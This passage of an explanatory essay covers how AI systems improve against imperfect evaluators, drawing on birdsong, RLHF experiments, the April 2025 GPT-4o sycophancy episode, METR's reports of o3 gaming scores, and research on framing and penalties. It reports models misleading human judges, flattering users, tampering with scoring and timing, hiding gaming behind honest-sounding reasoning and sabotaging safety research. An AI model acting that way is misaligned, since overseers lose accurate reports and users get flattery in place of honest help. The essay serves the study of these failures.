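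Some evidence suggests that people use a signal like the finch's. Gadagkar and colleagues cite studies in which musicians and speakers who make a mistake show a characteristic drop in electrical activity at the front of the scalp, which may be related to dopamine. However, this does not establish that the drop helps people learn.

### Where the standards came from

In the cases with reliable improvement, some earlier process had connected the standard to quality. The search by Singh and colleagues scored reward functions by how many meals the agent ate. Natural selection removed organisms with harmful evaluation networks. A finch's tutor is often his father, whose courtship song was presumably good enough to attract a mate. Curiosity is a partial exception because nobody had fitted it to the games' scores, but the games' designers had arranged the environment so that new things were usually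 worth finding.

If this explanation is right, changing the earlier process should change what the agent improves towards. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama in effect tested this by having Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches (*Mind the gap: Neural coding of species identity in birdsong prosody*, 2016). The young birds learned Bengalese finch syllables but sang them with zebra finch timing. Their evaluator therefore seems to judge syllables by a standard learned from the tutor and timing by an inherited one. The birds practised successfully, but the song they learned is wrong for their species.

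The pattern partly reflects which cases are available to study. Animals with badly misleading evaluators tend not to survive, and researchers are less likely to publish results on internal rewards that had no effect. These examples therefore don't show that evaluators are usually good.

### What does not carry over to language models

Language models also have something like a tutor, since pre-training exposes them to a great deal of competent human writing, from which they can learn what good programs look like. But a finch can compare every attempt with its memory of the one song it is copying, whereas a model writing a new program has no stored answer and has to estimate whether the program works. The measurements of self-judgement show that models often rank several attempts at the same problem poorly.

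The finch's evaluator is also fairly separate from the part of the brain that sings. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain region project to the song system, according to *Place preference and vocal learning*, and these are the ones that carry the song's error signals. By contrast, a language model that grades itself usually writes and judges with the same parameters. Even when the grader is a frozen copy, the model can try almost any text to exploit it, while a finch has far fewer sounds to try on its evaluator.

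In the finch, dopamine naturally links judgement to learning by reaching the circuits that learn the song. The designers of a language model have to build that link themselves.

The nearest equivalent of the box experiment would be to select a model's evaluator by how much true quality it produces in training, then remove the answer key and test whether the model keeps improving on new kinds of task. Yao and colleagues did part of this when they trained an agent's grades to match its results in a text game. They kept the game's score in the reward throughout, so their experiment cannot show what the agent would have done without it.

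## Approval and gameable scores: experiments and observations of released systems

Commercial chatbots learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a sample of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and the agent trains on those predictions. An output therefore gets a high reward if it looks good to people, whether or not it is good. On hard tasks, an agent may get more reward by making its mistakes difficult to notice than by making fewer of them.

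### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect by training two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question. The 10 programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

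The researchers trained the reading model with one of two reward models. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots, and the task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. There were too few human ratings of programs, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this measure because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. It correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts did with each other (0.63).

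| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed under the flawed rewards. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards were responsible rather than the training method.

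If half of the answers are right, the share of wrong verdicts is (1 − J)/2. On that assumption, training on the task-specific reward lowered the readers' J from 0.14 to −0.17, so an agent that then trained on their verdicts would have got worse. The readers were no less careful, but the model had learned to write arguments that they misjudged more often.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, its program fooled the evaluator while passing 26.8% of the full test suite, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3%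 but didn't fool the evaluator.

The models did not have to know that they were wrong, because training reinforces any accepted output, regardless of how the model judges it. Wen and colleagues tested their models with a type of probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance.

The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. Haste alone does not explain the result, though, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The programming experiment also trained the model on a weak test suite that imitates human judgement, rather than on human approval itself.

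### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

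OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how this can happen without a fault in either signal. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 25% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.600 to 0.575. If they make up 35%, the flattering reply wins by 0.605 to 0.560. Training follows the sign of the difference, so a modest change in the weights reverses what the model learns. (These numbers are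 invented, and OpenAI's account gives no real ones.)

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial had liked it. The trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward. Immediate ratings also cannot reflect how advice turns out later. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

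OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). That section could not prevent the release of a sycophantic model because no required test measured compliance with it.

The episode does not show how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI altered several things at once and has not described a version trained without the ratings. The model's hidden instructions may also have contributed. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery.

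### Models that recognize their own gaming

Automatic scores can fail in a similar way. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, found that some of them raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mainly discusses o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that retrieved the answer the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timing.

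METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where it had gamed the score, o3 reliably said that its actions were in line with what the user wanted, so it was not simply answering "no" to every question of this kind. Measuring how well it tells gaming from honest solutions would also require its answers about honest solutions.

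An early version of o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of its runs on METR's general set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could see the entire scoring function there. On one of those tasks, it gamed the score in every run. On another task, METR tried different instructions, such as telling the model to use the intended method or not to cheat, and the model still planned to game the score in most of the 20 attempts with each instruction. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR thinks the model probably recognized these scenarios as contrived.

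People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in this way. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR's tests give o3 no reward, so its gaming must have another source. METR infers that o3 learned it during training on similar tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this plausible with models whose training is public. After supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in an environment that allowed gaming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gamed 41% of its solutions to separate Python problems, up from 4% before this training. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. No public study compares o3 with a copy trained only on tasks that it could not game.

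The ten "no" answers are also limited evidence about what o3 was doing when it made the plan. They show that it could classify the plan correctly when asked, but it might not have made that judgement otherwise. Its private reasoning provides some evidence. OpenAI ran a METR classifier over the reasoning behind 2,752 queries, and the flagged cases that METR reviewed contained explicit reasoning about how to game the task.

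A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on coding tasks that the models could game. They report that in some settings, the resulting models gamed the tests while claiming in their written reasoning to solve the problem.

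### How far a score can depart from quality

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
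|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates of the model's ability is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same outputs. METR considers none of the three robust. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because it counts a cheated task as a failure even if the model could have solved it honestly. The highest counts cheated tasks as done, even though the requested work may not exist. The third leaves out the cheated runs, which removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

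METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Why recognition alone does not stop the gaming

A model can learn to produce work it recognizes as bad because, as explained in the theory section, its judgement has no effect unless it enters the reward, the training data or the choice of output. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts any program with the comment "all tests pass", including the comment earns 0.6 more reward on average. It would earn the same extra reward even if the agent could identify every such program as gamed.

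Suppose the designer adds the agent's judgement to the reward, and subtracts a penalty λ from every program that the agent flags as gamed. If it flags a share d of gamed programs and a share f of honest ones, honest work earns more on average when

$$\lambda\,(d-f) > 0.6$$

The difference d − f is Youden's index for the agent's judgement. When the index is 0.8, a penalty above 0.75 is enough, but when it is 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 6. No penalty works against a method of gaming that the agent never flags, and training will favour such methods once the penalty outweighs the gain from the others. METR therefore suggests using a detector to find flaws in the scoring and fixing those flaws instead of penalizing the model.

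*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports more hopeful results for penalties and related remedies. It tries them in a coding environment where a model can overwrite its own tests, and in a medical chat environment that partly rewards sycophancy. With the best remedies, Qwen3-4B performed about as well as it did when trained with no opportunity to game the reward.

Another approach is to teach the model the right standard before training it on the flawed reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded compliance. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded gaming.

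They measured the result on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming them. On one set, the ordinary model's gaming rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the rule also learned to game. Khursheed and colleagues repeated the training with about a quarter of each step devoted to questions about the rules, including some about gaming a metric. This did not reduce gaming on the coding tasks. The training included a reward from the judge for good conduct in conversation, but no reward for good conduct in the programs.

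A rule that only makes gaming rarer at the start may delay the problem very little. Suppose gaming always earns a reward and honest work never does. Under the idealized update from the theory section, with β = 1, the odds of gaming grow by a factor of 2.7 per round. A model that starts out gaming 0.3% of the time is then only about 2.3 rounds behind one that starts at 3%. The rule offers real protection only if it makes gaming so rare that it never appears among the sampled outputs.

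The training did have a lasting effect on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by counting certain phrases. Even after the models with the rule had learned to game coding tests, they gamed these tasks about half as often as the ordinary model. Khursheed and colleagues studied only one model size and trained it once on each version of the rules. Every coding environment in their training allowed gaming, which makes their test harsher than ordinary training.

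### Framing the same flawed reward differently

A model's instructions during training also affect what it learns from gaming. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Python solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. In some runs, they added an instruction to write code that would pass only that test. They then removed the instruction and tested the models on new problems.

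The models trained with the added instruction wrote more correct programs and gamed less than the model trained without it. With two of the four versions of the instruction, the model did better than before training, although every training example was a bad program. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model learned useful things from the examples, such as correct syntax, while the instruction kept it from learning to game in general. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

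This was supervised training, so the model copied given solutions instead of discovering them through reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the idea in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that in those experiments, models that learned to game coding tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt presented gaming as acceptable, the models still gamed the tasks but did not begin to behave badly elsewhere.

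Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hints in the prompt explained how to get around the tests. In some runs, the prompt also described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case". They scored each model on ten measures of misconduct, including deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and willingness to frame a colleague, with higher scores meaning worse behavior. Models that learned to game the tests without this description in the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Models that learned to game them with the description scored close to those that never learned to.

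Jose and Stastny also tried to establish the same view before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view, defended it in debates, and judged its own gamed programs more favourably. But after learning to game, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models without framing. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mostly on one of the ten measures, but the result held when they left that measure out. A model's stated standard was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from the flawed reward.

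The evidence for framing is still mixed. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, with four or five short runs per condition. Golechha and colleagues found that the average rate of misconduct was highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack, though they agree that low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. It is also unclear how often learning to game a score leads to wider misconduct that framing would need to prevent. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026) found that models could learn to game without becoming severely misaligned.

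*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method of labelling each piece of feedback with the kind of evaluation it came from. The model is meant to learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour people want, so that it behaves well when the label indicates a stronger evaluation. Only two small experiments have tested this so far.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, framing limited the harm from gaming but did not make the model solve the training tasks honestly. Framing also requires someone to know what is wrong with the reward. In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings in the training data. An instruction that described this pattern prevented most of the damage, while one that named a different feature did much worse. Small changes in wording could matter too. When a model was learning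 to agree with users about mathematics, telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.
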